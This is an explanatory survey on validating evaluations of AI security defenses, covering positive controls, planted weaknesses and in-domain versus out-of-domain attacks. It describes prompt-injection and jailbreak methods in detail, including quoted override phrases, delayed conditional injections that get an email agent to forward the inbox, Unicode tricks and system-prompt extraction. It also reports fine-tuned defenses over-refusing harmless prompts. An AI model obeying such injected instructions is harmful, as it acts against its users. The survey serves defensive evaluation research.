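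Random search succeeds only if both pixels land in the top 0.005 of a range 0.20 wide. The chance of this is 1 in 1,600 per try, or about 6% over 100 tries. Over many such pictures, the first attack would score 0, the second 1.0 and random search about 0.06. So if the first attack scored 0 against the original defense, that score is not evidence that the defense works, and the evaluator should repeat the evaluation with the second attack.

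### Results for 13 published defenses

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 pictures. For 11 of the defenses, the attack in the original evaluation scored below 0.95.

One of those 11 was a defense that nobody had yet broken. The original attack on it scored 0.04, meaning that on 96% of the pictures it missed an adversarial example known to exist. The evaluation code had a bug that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and gave the attack 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0. The corrected attack also cut the defense's accuracy under attack from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

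The paper's abstract states that stronger attacks, which break these defenses, pass the test. But in the detailed results, the original attack failed and the stronger one passed for only seven of the 11 defenses. For the other four, the stronger attack broke the defense and scored higher than the original attack, but still fell short of 0.95. So an attack that fails the test can still break a particular defense, but when it doesn't, that isn't reliable evidence that the defense works.

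Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed pictures away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified network classifies all the original pictures correctly, so this bug had no effect there. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

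The test's difficulty must be set carefully, because a good attack can fail if the planted weakness is more obscure than the defense's natural ones. The planted weakness gets harder to find with more inner copies and easier to find with more boundary copies. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search. An attack that doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version has failed the test.

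Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack must both change the label and evade detection. For these defenses, the detector must accept the boundary copy. However, the detector may reject very little in the modified task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector flags. For one such defense, the original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

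### Detection and attack strength

The controls in the previous section mostly check whether the pipeline reports a known success. Zimmermann and colleagues give the attack only the original picture, so it has to find a success by itself. Their test therefore checks the strength of the attack as well as the scoring.

In the invented example, if the evaluator feeds the planted picture (0.60, 0.60) directly into the modified network, the pipeline records a change of label. Detection therefore works, but the first attack still scores 0. Removing the rounding would not expose the attack's weakness, because the attack would then follow the gradient and succeed. The weakness appears only when the defense's rounding is in place, and the test keeps the rounding by leaving the feature extractor unchanged.

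A low score could be due to either the attack or the scoring. Running the planted example through the pipeline would show which. If the pipeline counts it as a success, the search is too weak, and if not, the scoring is broken. Zimmermann and colleagues don't describe this follow-up, but their method makes it easy because the evaluator already has the planted example. They stress that a failed test doesn't show whether the defense works, just as an error in a proof doesn't make the theorem false.

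### What carries over to language models

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) adapted the idea to text. It first tested two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. The attacks search for a short string of text that makes the model produce a chosen toxic phrase. They succeeded at most 8% of the time, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

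To find out, they built puzzles with known solutions from GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They took snippets of Wikipedia, tried a large number of strings in front of each one, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After the word "Barack", for example, it nearly always produces "Obama", but if the preceding text is "The first name [", it may produce a closing bracket instead. In each puzzle, the attack must find text that triggers one of these rare continuations. A solution must exist because this brute-force search has already found one.

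| Method | Puzzles solved | Puzzles solved with 10 times as much text to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The low success rates against Vicuna were therefore no evidence that it was robust. The figures describe attacks and models from 2023, but the same reasoning applies to any later attack. Unlike the image test, the puzzles used a model with no safety training, GPT-2, which had none of the obstacles that Vicuna might present. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that fails on the easier model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. But an attack that solved every puzzle might still have failed against Vicuna because of Vicuna's training.

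Several of the simpler checks also transfer. More attempts should never lower an attack's best result, and an optimized attack should beat an unoptimized one given the same number of attempts. If a filter blocks messages whose suspicion score is above a threshold, raising the threshold until the filter blocks nothing should let more attacks through.

The check that removes the cap on pixel changes doesn't transfer well to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that research on these models has no agreed equivalent of the cap, since any text might cause a violation. Without a limit, some successes reveal no meaningful weakness, such as when a model repeats a harmful passage that the user supplied. Success is also harder to define when the goal is "harmful" text than when it is a wrong label. It is easier to define for prompt injection, where the goal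 can be a definite event such as sending an email to the attacker.

The search is also harder. Text changes in whole words or parts of words, so gradients give less guidance than they do with pixels, and Rando and colleagues describe some of the resulting searches as close to random. This weakens another old check, which is to test an attack on an undefended model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that attacks with full access to a model could generally break undefended image classifiers completely, but that this isn't true of language models. An automated attack that fails on an undefended language model may therefore be working as designed, whereas the same failure on an image classifier would almost certainly mean the attack has a bug.

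The nearest equivalent of the image test for the email agent would be to train a known weakness into a copy of the fine-tuned model, such as accepting any change of address that cites an invoice number. The evaluators would then check whether their search for attacks finds it. This extrapolates from the image test and is not an established method. The extra training could alter the defense, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues leave the feature extractor untouched. Evaluators also could not easily tell whether the planted weakness was about as hard to find as a natural one, because there is no common measure of distance between texts.

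### Zeros that stronger attacks overturned

Weak attacks are a fairly common explanation for a near-zero ASR. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported near-zero ASRs for most of them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, used generous computing budgets, and reached an ASR above 90% for most of the 12.

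Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's evaluation procedure, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. With much the same kind of scoring, the original evaluations had recorded almost no successes, while the improved attacks produced a great many. A control that tested only whether the scoring could detect a success would probably have passed in many of the original evaluations, and the reported zeros would have looked sound. This is an inference, because they did not run such controls.

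Many of the original evaluations reused fixed collections of attack prompts that had worked on earlier models. These prompts can be good controls for detection if they still succeed on some undefended model, but they make poor test attacks because an attacker who knows about the defense will try something else.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defenses. On a selected subset of scenarios, a fixed attack never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Because people broke the defense in every scenario, these scenarios can serve as test cases with known solutions, like the GPT-2 puzzles. The automated search's 69% is well below the pass mark for the image test. The comparison is rough, because that pass mark was chosen for images and the human result combines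 many people's efforts, but it shows that an attack can overturn published results and still fail in many scenarios where success is possible.

### Showing that a test can be passed

The same difficulty arises for any test that finds nothing. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) faced it outside security defenses, in *SteerCheck*, a paper on activation steering. This technique changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state. They wanted to know whether a vector's effect was specific to the concept it was meant to represent, or whether other vectors would work as well.

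Their acceptance test compares the vector with three families of randomly generated vectors. The vector must beat each family on both its average effect and its effect in the cases where it works worst. All six comparisons use a significance level of 0.01 after correction for multiple testing. The main vector they audited, which was meant to make a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes, failed the test.

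A failure is informative only if a pass was possible, and in an early screen it was not. The screen used 100 random vectors per family, so the smallest corrected p-value that any vector could obtain was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was too high to pass. Luo and colleagues raised the number to 320 for the audit, which made a pass arithmetically possible. They then ran positive controls with 999 random vectors per family, and they fixed the design and the pass criteria before looking at the confirmation data.

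The main control, a vector meant to make a model continue English text in French, passed in both models tested. A vector meant to reduce toxic language, included for comparison, passed in one model and failed in the other. These three passes in four cases show that the complete test can be passed.

The calculation assumes that, if the vector had no specific effect, each pair of examples used to build it was equally likely to have been the other way round. Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis while allowing a small departure from this assumption, and none of the three results still passed. The departure was Γ = 1.10, which in the usual definition means odds of up to 1.1 to 1 instead of even odds.

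Luo and colleagues also measured how strong an effect had to be for the test to detect it. They constructed vectors with a known alignment to the direction that most changes the behavior, where 1 is perfect alignment. Under a simpler decision rule, and for the average effect only, the test detected an alignment of 0.20 but not 0.15 or lower. The vector in the main audit had an alignment of about 0.15, near the limit of what this part of the test could detect. They have no such measurements for the cases where a vector works least well, so the sensitivity of the complete test is unknown.

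## What makes a control in-domain or out-of-domain

An attack can be in-domain for one defense and out-of-domain for another, so evaluators have to work out the domain separately for each defense. Under the definition proposed here, a defense's domain is every attack its developers used to train it, set its thresholds, or choose its final version. A control is out-of-domain if it falls outside the families of those attacks in the respects that matter to the defense and the pipeline.

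### Attacks that shaped the defense

A defense's domain includes the attacks it was trained on and any attacks its developers used to tune or select it. For example, a filter that scores text for suspicion needs a cutoff. If developers choose the cutoff by checking which attacks it blocks, they have fitted the filter to those attacks, even if they never trained on them. Similarly, if a team fine-tunes ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate on a public benchmark, that benchmark is part of the domain.

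This kind of selection can occur even in work designed to avoid it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well classifiers detect malicious prompts from datasets left out of their training. But when comparing language models, Fomin chose the layer of each model that the classifier would read based on the classifier's accuracy on those same datasets. The held-out results may therefore be slightly too high.

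Whether a control is in-domain or out-of-domain also depends on what the defense's developers knew. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each of several named answers. If software used Laya to sort support tickets, for example, an attacker who wrote part of a ticket could try to shift the answer. Khan and P divided their attacks into four build families, which a defense could draw on, and nine held-out families, which it couldn't. They then wrote two sanitizers, programs that clean the text before the model reads it. They based one on the build families alone and froze its code before any held-out results existed. They wrote the other with the full list of families in mind, though also before seeing results.

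Three of the held-out families add a sentence to the text: a reworded command, fake chat markup, or a claim that someone has already confirmed the answer. These sentences succeeded 36.8% of the time against a fine-tuned version of Laya, 27.0% with the frozen sanitizer and 15.5% with the other sanitizer, which Khan and P label "informed". For tricks with Unicode characters, such as invisible letters, the rates were 34.9%, 23.7% and 1.5%. Khan and P are right not to present the informed sanitizer's figures as held-out results, because developers who know that a family exists can build a defense against it without testing on it.

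Some defenses are not fitted to attacks. A rule that lets an agent email only approved recipients has no training data, so its domain is the set of attacks its designers planned for.

### How a control can differ from those attacks

A control can differ in at least seven ways from the attacks in a defense's domain. The table gives examples for the invented email agent, whose training attacks included override sentences. The list combines differences examined in various studies and is not a standard classification.

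| Respect | Training attack | Control that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Ignore your earlier instructions" | The same command in other words |
| Mechanism | A command that claims to replace the user's | A false fact that the agent acts on |
| Delivery channel | The body of an email | A calendar entry or a retrieved document |
| Number of turns | Takes effect as soon as the agent reads it | Waits for a later message from the user |
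| Attacker's goal | Forward the inbox | Delete a meeting |
| Language | English | Portuguese |
| Generator | Templates written by the developers | Attacks from outside testers or another program |

Which of these differences matter depends on the defense, and studies have isolated the effect of only a few, including the delivery channel. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) gave a small language model math problems, then showed it misleading or hostile content and recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer. Across six snapshots of models being trained to resist such content in follow-up chat messages, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time when delivered that way, but 53% of the time when the same text appeared as a retrieved document.

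The training may not explain all of that jump, because documents also influenced the original model more than follow-up messages did. Its attack success rate for explicit injections was about 70% in follow-up messages and 92–96% in the other channels. The main evaluation in *TRACER* uses new math problems but the same types of attack as the training. A control from that test set would therefore have an in-domain mechanism, even if it arrived through a new channel.

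The text around an injection can also change the result. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested three publicly released detectors on one family of injections, both in short documents and in an agent's longer, structured tool outputs. PIShield caught the fewest injections in the documents, 13.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but reduced the attack success rate on the agent the most, from 34.3% to 9.7%. The researchers attribute the reversal to the change in input, so moving an attack to a new setting can make a defense look better as well as worse.

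The evidence about language is weaker. Khan and P's English attack sentences succeeded 30.4% of the time on their four main test sets and 52.0% of the time in texts in other languages. They did not test why, and the sets also differed in other ways.

The generator matters because a program that writes attacks tends to repeat itself. Szczepaniak and colleagues used one program to write both training and test injections, and separated the two sets by identification number. They found that the program had produced only 927 distinct payloads for 2,002 ordinary test injections. All 927 matched a payload in the training pool, either word for word or with one text containing the other. They did not report how well their retrained detectors caught these injections, because the figure would have measured memorization.

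### Delayed injections

The delayed injection is the clearest example of an attack that leaves a defense's domain while changing almost nothing else. An ordinary injection tells the agent to act at once, for example to forward all emails to the attacker. Szczepaniak and colleagues rewrote each injection as a conditional instruction, for example to forward all emails when the user says "thanks". The agent reads either version in the first turn, during a harmless task, and the user says the trigger phrase in the second. Both versions have the same goal, appear in the same document and run in the same test environment.

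Szczepaniak and colleagues tried both immediate and delayed injections on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 fine-tuned against prompt injection. No immediate injection succeeded, but 11.8% of 2,002 delayed injections did, all in the second turn. The researchers explain that the instruction has by then moved from untrusted tool output into the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted.

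A second chance alone doesn't explain why the delayed attacks worked. In a related test of seven models without an added defense, the immediate version ran through the same two turns and never succeeded in the second. But the two versions differ in wording as well as timing, because only the delayed one contains a condition. To separate these effects, an evaluator could write a conditional instruction whose condition is already met when the agent first reads it.

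Fine-tuning helped against delayed injections, which succeeded 27.3% of the time on the underlying model. The defense stopped more than half of an attack family that its training had not included, so delayed injections were only partly outside its domain.

### A matter of degree

Fomin's results show how widely this distance can vary. The classifiers in that study predict whether a prompt is malicious from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. The data came from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, other attacks and ordinary text. Fomin compared standard cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out.

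The comparison uses the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in standard cross-validation to 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, and every AUC in standard cross-validation was above 0.99.

One possible reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to recognize. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from up to 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognized one of them could label its prompts correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, because removing the identified shortcuts barely changed the AUC.

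Some left-out datasets were much further from the training data than others. For one dataset, accuracy was 97.9% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from it and 96.7% when it had not. For another, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The type of attack did not predict these differences well. InjecAgent and BIPIA both consist mainly of injections hidden in outside content, but when each was left out, the Llama-based classifier's accuracy was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA.

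Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. For injections in outside content, accuracy barely changed, from 62.3% with single datasets left out to 61.6% with the whole category left out. For direct harmful requests, it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Detection also depended on the language model behind the classifier. The classifier built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the InjecAgent attacks, which the Llama-based one almost always caught.

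These figures describe classifiers, not attacks on a complete agent, and the AUC depends on the harmless datasets as well as the malicious ones. Even so, they make it hard to defend labeling a control as simply in-domain or out-of-domain. Evaluators tell readers more by stating how the control differs, for example "same mechanism, new channel, one extra turn".

### Borderline cases

Some candidates are hard to classify because they look new in one respect and old in others. The simplest case is a paraphrase of a training attack. Only the wording changes, so it would normally be in-domain, and Khan and P's fine-tuning experiment supports this. They trained Laya on a single build family of five fixed commands, such as "Ignore all previous instructions and answer neutral," and compared it with a model trained on the same number of rows without the added attacks. On the three held-out sentence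 families, the attack success rate was about 34% for the comparison model and 30 points lower for the model trained on the commands.

Among other things, the frozen sanitizer deletes sentences that match a list of known phrases. It reduced the ASR from 22.9% to 6.5% for the two build families that add sentences or labels, but left it at 27.0% for the held-out sentences. A paraphrase can therefore be in-domain for a fine-tuned model but mostly out-of-domain for a phrase filter based on the same families.

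Fine-tuned models can be sensitive to wording too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested fine-tuned defenses on harmless prompts. Adding one word that is common in attacks, such as "override", raised the rate of refusals by up to 50%, while adding a random technical term did not. Refusals also depended on a question's position in the prompt. When each prompt contained two exam questions, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After fine-tuning with a defense called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second.

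Li and colleagues measured false refusals rather than missed attacks, so their results show that these defenses respond to surface cues but don't show that an attack without those cues would succeed. The response to cues is still a reason for evaluators to be careful with a paraphrase that drops the usual vocabulary or moves the injection to an unusual place, because it may be further from the training attacks than it looks.

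Another borderline case is a new goal in an old template, such as an override sentence followed by an instruction to delete a meeting rather than forward the inbox. A defense that reacts to the override sentence should react the same way whatever follows it, so the attack is in-domain for that defense. But it may be new to the judge, which now has to detect a deleted meeting instead of a sent email. The goal can also affect whether the agent complies. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B carried out delayed injections for only seven of nine kinds of goal.

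A family can also have a new name but an old surface form. Khan and P list commands and claims of prior approval as separate families, which makes sense because one gives an order and the other supplies false evidence. Yet training on commands alone protected the model against the held-out sentence families as a group. Training on bare labels, such as "Label: neutral", worked almost as well, with a 29-point cut. Khan and P conclude that the surface form transfers, namely a sentence in the text that names one of the possible answers. For this defense, then, the held-out families were close to the training data. Grouping attacks by mechanism is useful for describing them, but the groups may not match the differences that affect a particular defense.

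The last case is a public attack that the developers of the new defense never used, but that may have appeared in the base model's earlier safety training. Outside evaluators usually can't inspect that training data, but they can get a hint by running the attack without the new defense. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested seven models without an added defense, and five carried out immediate injections in at most 0.1% of cases. Earlier training is a likely reason, although the test doesn't establish it.

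If the model's earlier training included similar attacks, it makes sense to count the attack as in-domain, because the evaluation tests the whole system and that training helped to shape it. In practice, testing the attack on the undefended model often settles the question. If the attack fails, it can't serve as a positive control for that model. If it succeeds, any earlier training on similar attacks did not make the model resistant to it.

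### An empirical criterion

Names and categories are unreliable, so it would help to measure how close a candidate is to a defense's training attacks. A candidate could be considered in-domain for a defense if training on that defense's attack families sharply lowers the candidate's ASR. This criterion is a proposal, not an established method.

To classify a candidate control as in-domain or out-of-domain, evaluators need two models that differ only in their training data. One is trained on the defense's attack families, and the other on the same amount of data without those attacks. Evaluators then run the candidate against both models, along with attacks from the training families for comparison.

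Khan and P added 761 rows to Laya's training data. These rows contained attacks from all four build families for one model and unchanged copies of existing rows for the other. Khan and P calculated each attack success rate (ASR) over the questions that the models answered correctly without an attack. An attack succeeded if it produced the attacker's chosen answer, except that any wrong answer counted for Unicode tricks and filler text. The relative cuts in the table are calculated from their rates.

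| Attacks | ASR without attack training | ASR with attack training | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and bare labels (used in training) | 20.0% | 0.4% | 98% |
| Held-out sentences | 33.4% | 3.4% | 90% |
| Disguised commands, and filler that names an answer | 15.1% | 6.6% | 56% |
| Edited descriptions and decoy answers | 5.0% | 2.9% | 42% |
| Unicode tricks and neutral filler | 25.4% | 20.2% | 20% |

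The model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by an estimated 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the cuts don't seem to be the result of breaking the model. By the proposed criterion, the held-out sentences are clearly in-domain, Unicode tricks and neutral filler look out-of-domain, and disguised commands and filler that names an answer fall in between.

The row for that last result combines two families that behaved differently. The ASR of neutral filler fell by 7.4 points from about 17%, while that of Unicode tricks fell by only 3.0 points from about 35%. The filler result is unsurprising, since one of the build families is also neutral filler.

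The small drop in attack success rate (ASR) for Unicode tricks doesn't prove that they were unfamiliar to the defense. Character noise, one of the attack families used to build the defense, includes typos, look-alike letters and invisible spaces. When Khan and P trained a model on character noise alone, the ASR of character noise fell by only 5.8 points, and that of Unicode tricks fell by 3.7. An attack can therefore keep succeeding because the defense has no good way to stop it, whether or not the developers trained on it. A small drop indicates that an attack is far from the training attacks only if the ASR of a related training family fell sharply.

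Training a defense on a candidate control can help separate unfamiliar attacks from difficult ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained several defenses on delayed injections, which succeeded 34.3% of the time on an undefended agent. Retraining reduced the attack success rate from 22.7% to 7.5% with the detector Prompt Guard 2 and from 31.7% to 8.1% with another detector, PIGuard. Lack of exposure explains much of these detectors' earlier weakness. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, the rate fell only from 11.8% to 9.6%, so delayed injections may be difficult for that kind of defense as well as unfamiliar. However, the retraining was short, and more might have helped.

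### What the criterion misses

The criterion can't distinguish a candidate that is close to the training attacks from a defense that generalizes well. If fine-tuning taught a model to ignore every instruction in outside material, ASR would fall even for very different attacks, and all of them would count as in-domain. In Khan and P's study, even training on neutral filler, which contains no instructions, lowered the ASR of the held-out sentences by 15.8 points. Filler and commands have little in common as attacks, so the drop must have come from a broader change in how the model handles added text.

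AdvGuard illustrates the same ambiguity. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built this detector, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, to stop attackers from extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers give a model. They trained it on three attack families at a time and tested it on a fourth. It detected between 99.90% and 100% of the attacks from each unseen family, with a mean of 99.98% and no false alarms. Fomin's classifiers, by contrast, did much worse on unseen datasets.

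The four families may not have been very different, though. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, and its final classifier receives only the strength and arrangement of those links, not the text. Attacks that keep rephrasing a request produce groups of strongly linked queries, whatever words they use. Nayan and colleagues designed the detector around this pattern, and they don't report a separate measure of how different the families were. The result is good evidence that AdvGuard can detect new attacks that work this way, but weaker evidence about attacks that don't.

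An attack that extracts the prompt with one question, or with a few dissimilar ones, would be a better candidate for an out-of-domain control. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that direct attacks can succeed in one turn and that repeated queries need not resemble each other. Such a control would also go through a different part of the defense, because AdvGuard doesn't use the classifier that reads the links until there are 30 linked queries. Before that, it relies on a separate model that examines each query by itself.

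The criterion also works only if the candidate attack often succeeds without the defense's training. In Khan and P's experiment, edited descriptions and decoy answers started at a 5.0% success rate, which left little room for a reduction. Earlier training can cause the same problem. If it has already made a model resistant to an attack, further training will change little, and the attack will wrongly look out-of-domain. Both of Khan and P's models had already been trained on 109 rows with written injections, so the comparison shows only the effect of the additional attacks.

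Many evaluators can't run the test because they have access to the finished defense but not to its training data or an equivalent model trained without the attacks. Those who can run it should repeat the training. Khan and P trained each model in this experiment only once. When they retrained an earlier version of Laya with a different random seed, each family's ASR changed by an average of 1.1 points, so chance could explain a cut of a point or two but not one of 30 points.

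A family's average ASR can be low even when some of its attacks still work. Against the model trained on all four build families, held-out strings that aimed for a particular answer succeeded 5.3% of the time on average. When Khan and P picked the best of 34 such strings for each question, the rate rose to 57.9%. Evaluators who need a known success would pick those strings, so a control can defeat the defense even if its family counts as in-domain under the criterion.

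## Why in-domain controls give weaker evidence

In-domain controls are usually the easiest positive controls to obtain, because developers already have attacks from the families they trained on. Suppose the evaluators of the email agent run one of these attacks, an override sentence, on the original model without the fine-tuning. The agent forwards the inbox, the evaluators find the messages in the attacker's mailbox, and the pipeline records a success. They now know that the pipeline can detect a successful override sentence, but they know much less about whether it can detect a successful forged correction, which they need to know to interpret their 0 in 100.

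Researchers use positive controls, but no published work on AI security appears to name this limitation. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) comes close. It studies instructions hidden in software that a language model helps to analyze, and its controls "answer different questions and are not pooled". One positive control puts instruction-like text in the analyst's own messages, which the system should trust, to check that the system can still obey a legitimate request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a similar point about an attack success rate, which describes one set of attacks, system configurations, outputs and decisions about success, so a broader claim needs further argument. The argument here therefore combines work on attack detection, statistics and the philosophy of science.

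### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. A passed control is evidence that a pipeline works to the extent that the control would have failed if the pipeline had a relevant fault, meaning one that could hide successes of the test attacks.
2. Some faults hide successes only when the attack is unlike those the developers worked with.
3. In-domain controls usually pass despite such faults.

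If all three are true and the test attacks are unfamiliar, passing an in-domain control does little to rule out the most important faults.

The premise about evidence resembles what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes severity as the degree to which an observation would have come out differently if the hypothesis had been false. A control that passes whether or not the pipeline works is not a severe test of the pipeline.

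The judge in the email example could have a fault that affects only unfamiliar attacks. It might detect the attacker's address whenever an override sentence gets the agent to type it, but miss every successful attack in which forged corrections get the agent to save the address as a contact and send the invoices to the contact's name.

Ordinary design choices can create faults that affect only some attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a different rule for each of several categories to decide whether an injection worked. It looks for decodable base64 text in one, an emoji in another, and non-English output or a scam link in others, and uses a language model as the judge for the rest. Simple rules work well when success leaves a clear mark, but an error in the emoji rule would hide only the emoji attacks, and a control from the scam category would still pass. The delivery defect Shaw found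 was also selective, because some payloads still reached the agent.

Particle physicists can face the same problem when they validate data in a control region, the part of the data where they can make reliable statistical checks. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested an attack that altered a dataset of Higgs events. The attack had to preserve the distribution of each variable and the linear correlations between variables only inside the control region. It fooled the classifier on nearly 80% of events over the full dataset, and the paper concludes that it would probably pass the standard checks in the control region. The researchers designed the attack to do both, so the result shows that such a fault is possible, but not how often one occurs by accident.

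In-domain controls generally pass despite these faults, but there are exceptions. For example, an agent might happen to respond to one override sentence by saving the attacker's address as a contact, and that control would expose the faulty judge. Three common features of how developers build defenses and tests make such exceptions less likely.

### Controls that the defense suppresses

Developers build a defense to stop the attacks in its domain, so an in-domain control will probably fail on the defended system. If the evaluation pipeline records no success, either the defense stopped the attack or the pipeline missed it. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports a 0% attack success rate, which could result from a good defense or from an evaluation pipeline that failed whenever the defense was on. None of its 55 attack types could therefore serve as a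 positive control for the defended system.

Evaluators learn little about whether their pipeline works from the failure of an attack that rarely succeeds, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an override sentence still succeeds against the fine-tuned email agent 5% of the time, and a working pipeline records 95% of successes. A working pipeline will then record no success in about 95% of attempts, and a broken pipeline that never records successes will record none in any attempt. Seeing no success in one attempt therefore multiplies the odds that the pipeline is broken by only about 1.05. With an out-of-domain attack that succeeds 90% of the time, it would multiply those odds by about 7.

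Evaluators can remove the ambiguity by opening the attacker's mailbox after every attempt. Any success they find is a valid control, even if it comes from an attack family the defense was trained on. At a 5% success rate, however, they will need about 20 attempts per success. Running the attack on the undefended model is quicker because it succeeds often there, but this misses faults that appear only when the defense is on.

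### Judges and controls from the same source

The judge, the labels used to train the defense and the controls often come from one collection of attacks, so all three can have the same blind spots. Suppose the developers of the email agent label a set of recorded attacks, use some to train the defense and others to train a judge, and keep the rest as controls. If the labelers marked an attack as a success only when the agent visibly followed a command, the judge's training data has no labeled success in which the agent acted on a false fact. The controls can't expose this gap, because they too include only successes in which the agent visibly followed a command.

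*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows how a classifier can learn accidental features of its data. A probe is a simple classifier that, like Fomin's, reads a language model's activations. In the standard training data for injection-detecting probes, the harmless examples differed from the attacks in their position in the conversation or in what the agent had read, and none had the attacks' formatting. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing position or formatting.

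To block these shortcuts, the paper pairs each formatted attack in the training data with a "clean twin" that has the same position and tool output but no injection. It also adds harmless requests formatted like the attacks, and attacks in plain text. These probes detect injections and don't judge whether they succeeded, but a judge trained on similar data could learn similar shortcuts. Controls from that data would then have the formatting that the judge relies on.

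Automated attack searches can link the judge and the control even more tightly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish the evaluation that guides an attack from the one that produces the final result. This matters for controls because a search keeps the attacks that its judge scores as successes. If evaluators take a control from such a search and score it with the same judge, it will almost certainly pass. A person who checks the control can remove attempts that the judge wrongly accepted, but can't recover successes that the judge missed, because the search didn't keep them.

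Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a similar circularity in neuroscience. Researchers used brain activity and features from CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to reconstruct pictures that people were imagining. In a reanalysis, reconstructions from the CLIP features alone looked substantially different from the target pictures. Yet a test that also used CLIP features matched them to the correct picture rather than a wrong one about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Pixel correlation, which doesn't depend on CLIP, was near chance. The reanalysis is an unreviewed preprint, and Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they are among its authors.

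A label can also be poor evidence that an attack worked. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector classifies it as harmless, whether or not the text goes on to cause harm. This is reasonable for measuring a detector, but such a success can't serve as a positive control for a pipeline that measures harm. By contrast, *Confidently Wrong* runs real injections through two small open models to see whether they comply, and subtracts the rate at which the models behave the same way without an injection.

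### Pipelines debugged on familiar attacks

Developers debug a pipeline with the attacks they have. When a known attack succeeds but the pipeline records nothing, they correct the delivery code or add a pattern to the judge, then run the attack again until it registers. When evaluators later use that attack as a control, it passes partly because of this debugging. The developers had no occasion to fix faults that only other attacks would trigger.

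*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured how far this kind of tuning carries over in intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in records of computer activity. It used 26 types of attack, written in two batches. The researchers finalized the detection rules and exceptions using only the 16 types in the first batch, then measured recall, the share of attacks detected, on both batches.

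| Tuned detector | Recall on the 16 types used for tuning | Recall on the later types |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Graph fusion | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 0.93 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that testing detectors on attacks a team already knows overstates how well they will detect the next attack. Some of the drop in detection may have occurred because the later attacks were harder for any detector to find. Testing detectors tuned on neither batch of attacks would help separate the two explanations. The study also measures detectors rather than evaluation pipelines, whose faults may not follow the same pattern. Still, developers build an evaluation pipeline with handwritten delivery code and success rules in a similar way to a rule-based detector.

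In a related study of network traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from six known families, with about 1% false alarms. The paper calls these figures "a ceiling, not an estimate of field performance" because it split the traffic at random into training and test records, so the test records resembled the training records. An in-domain control also resembles the training data, so a pass shows only best-case performance.

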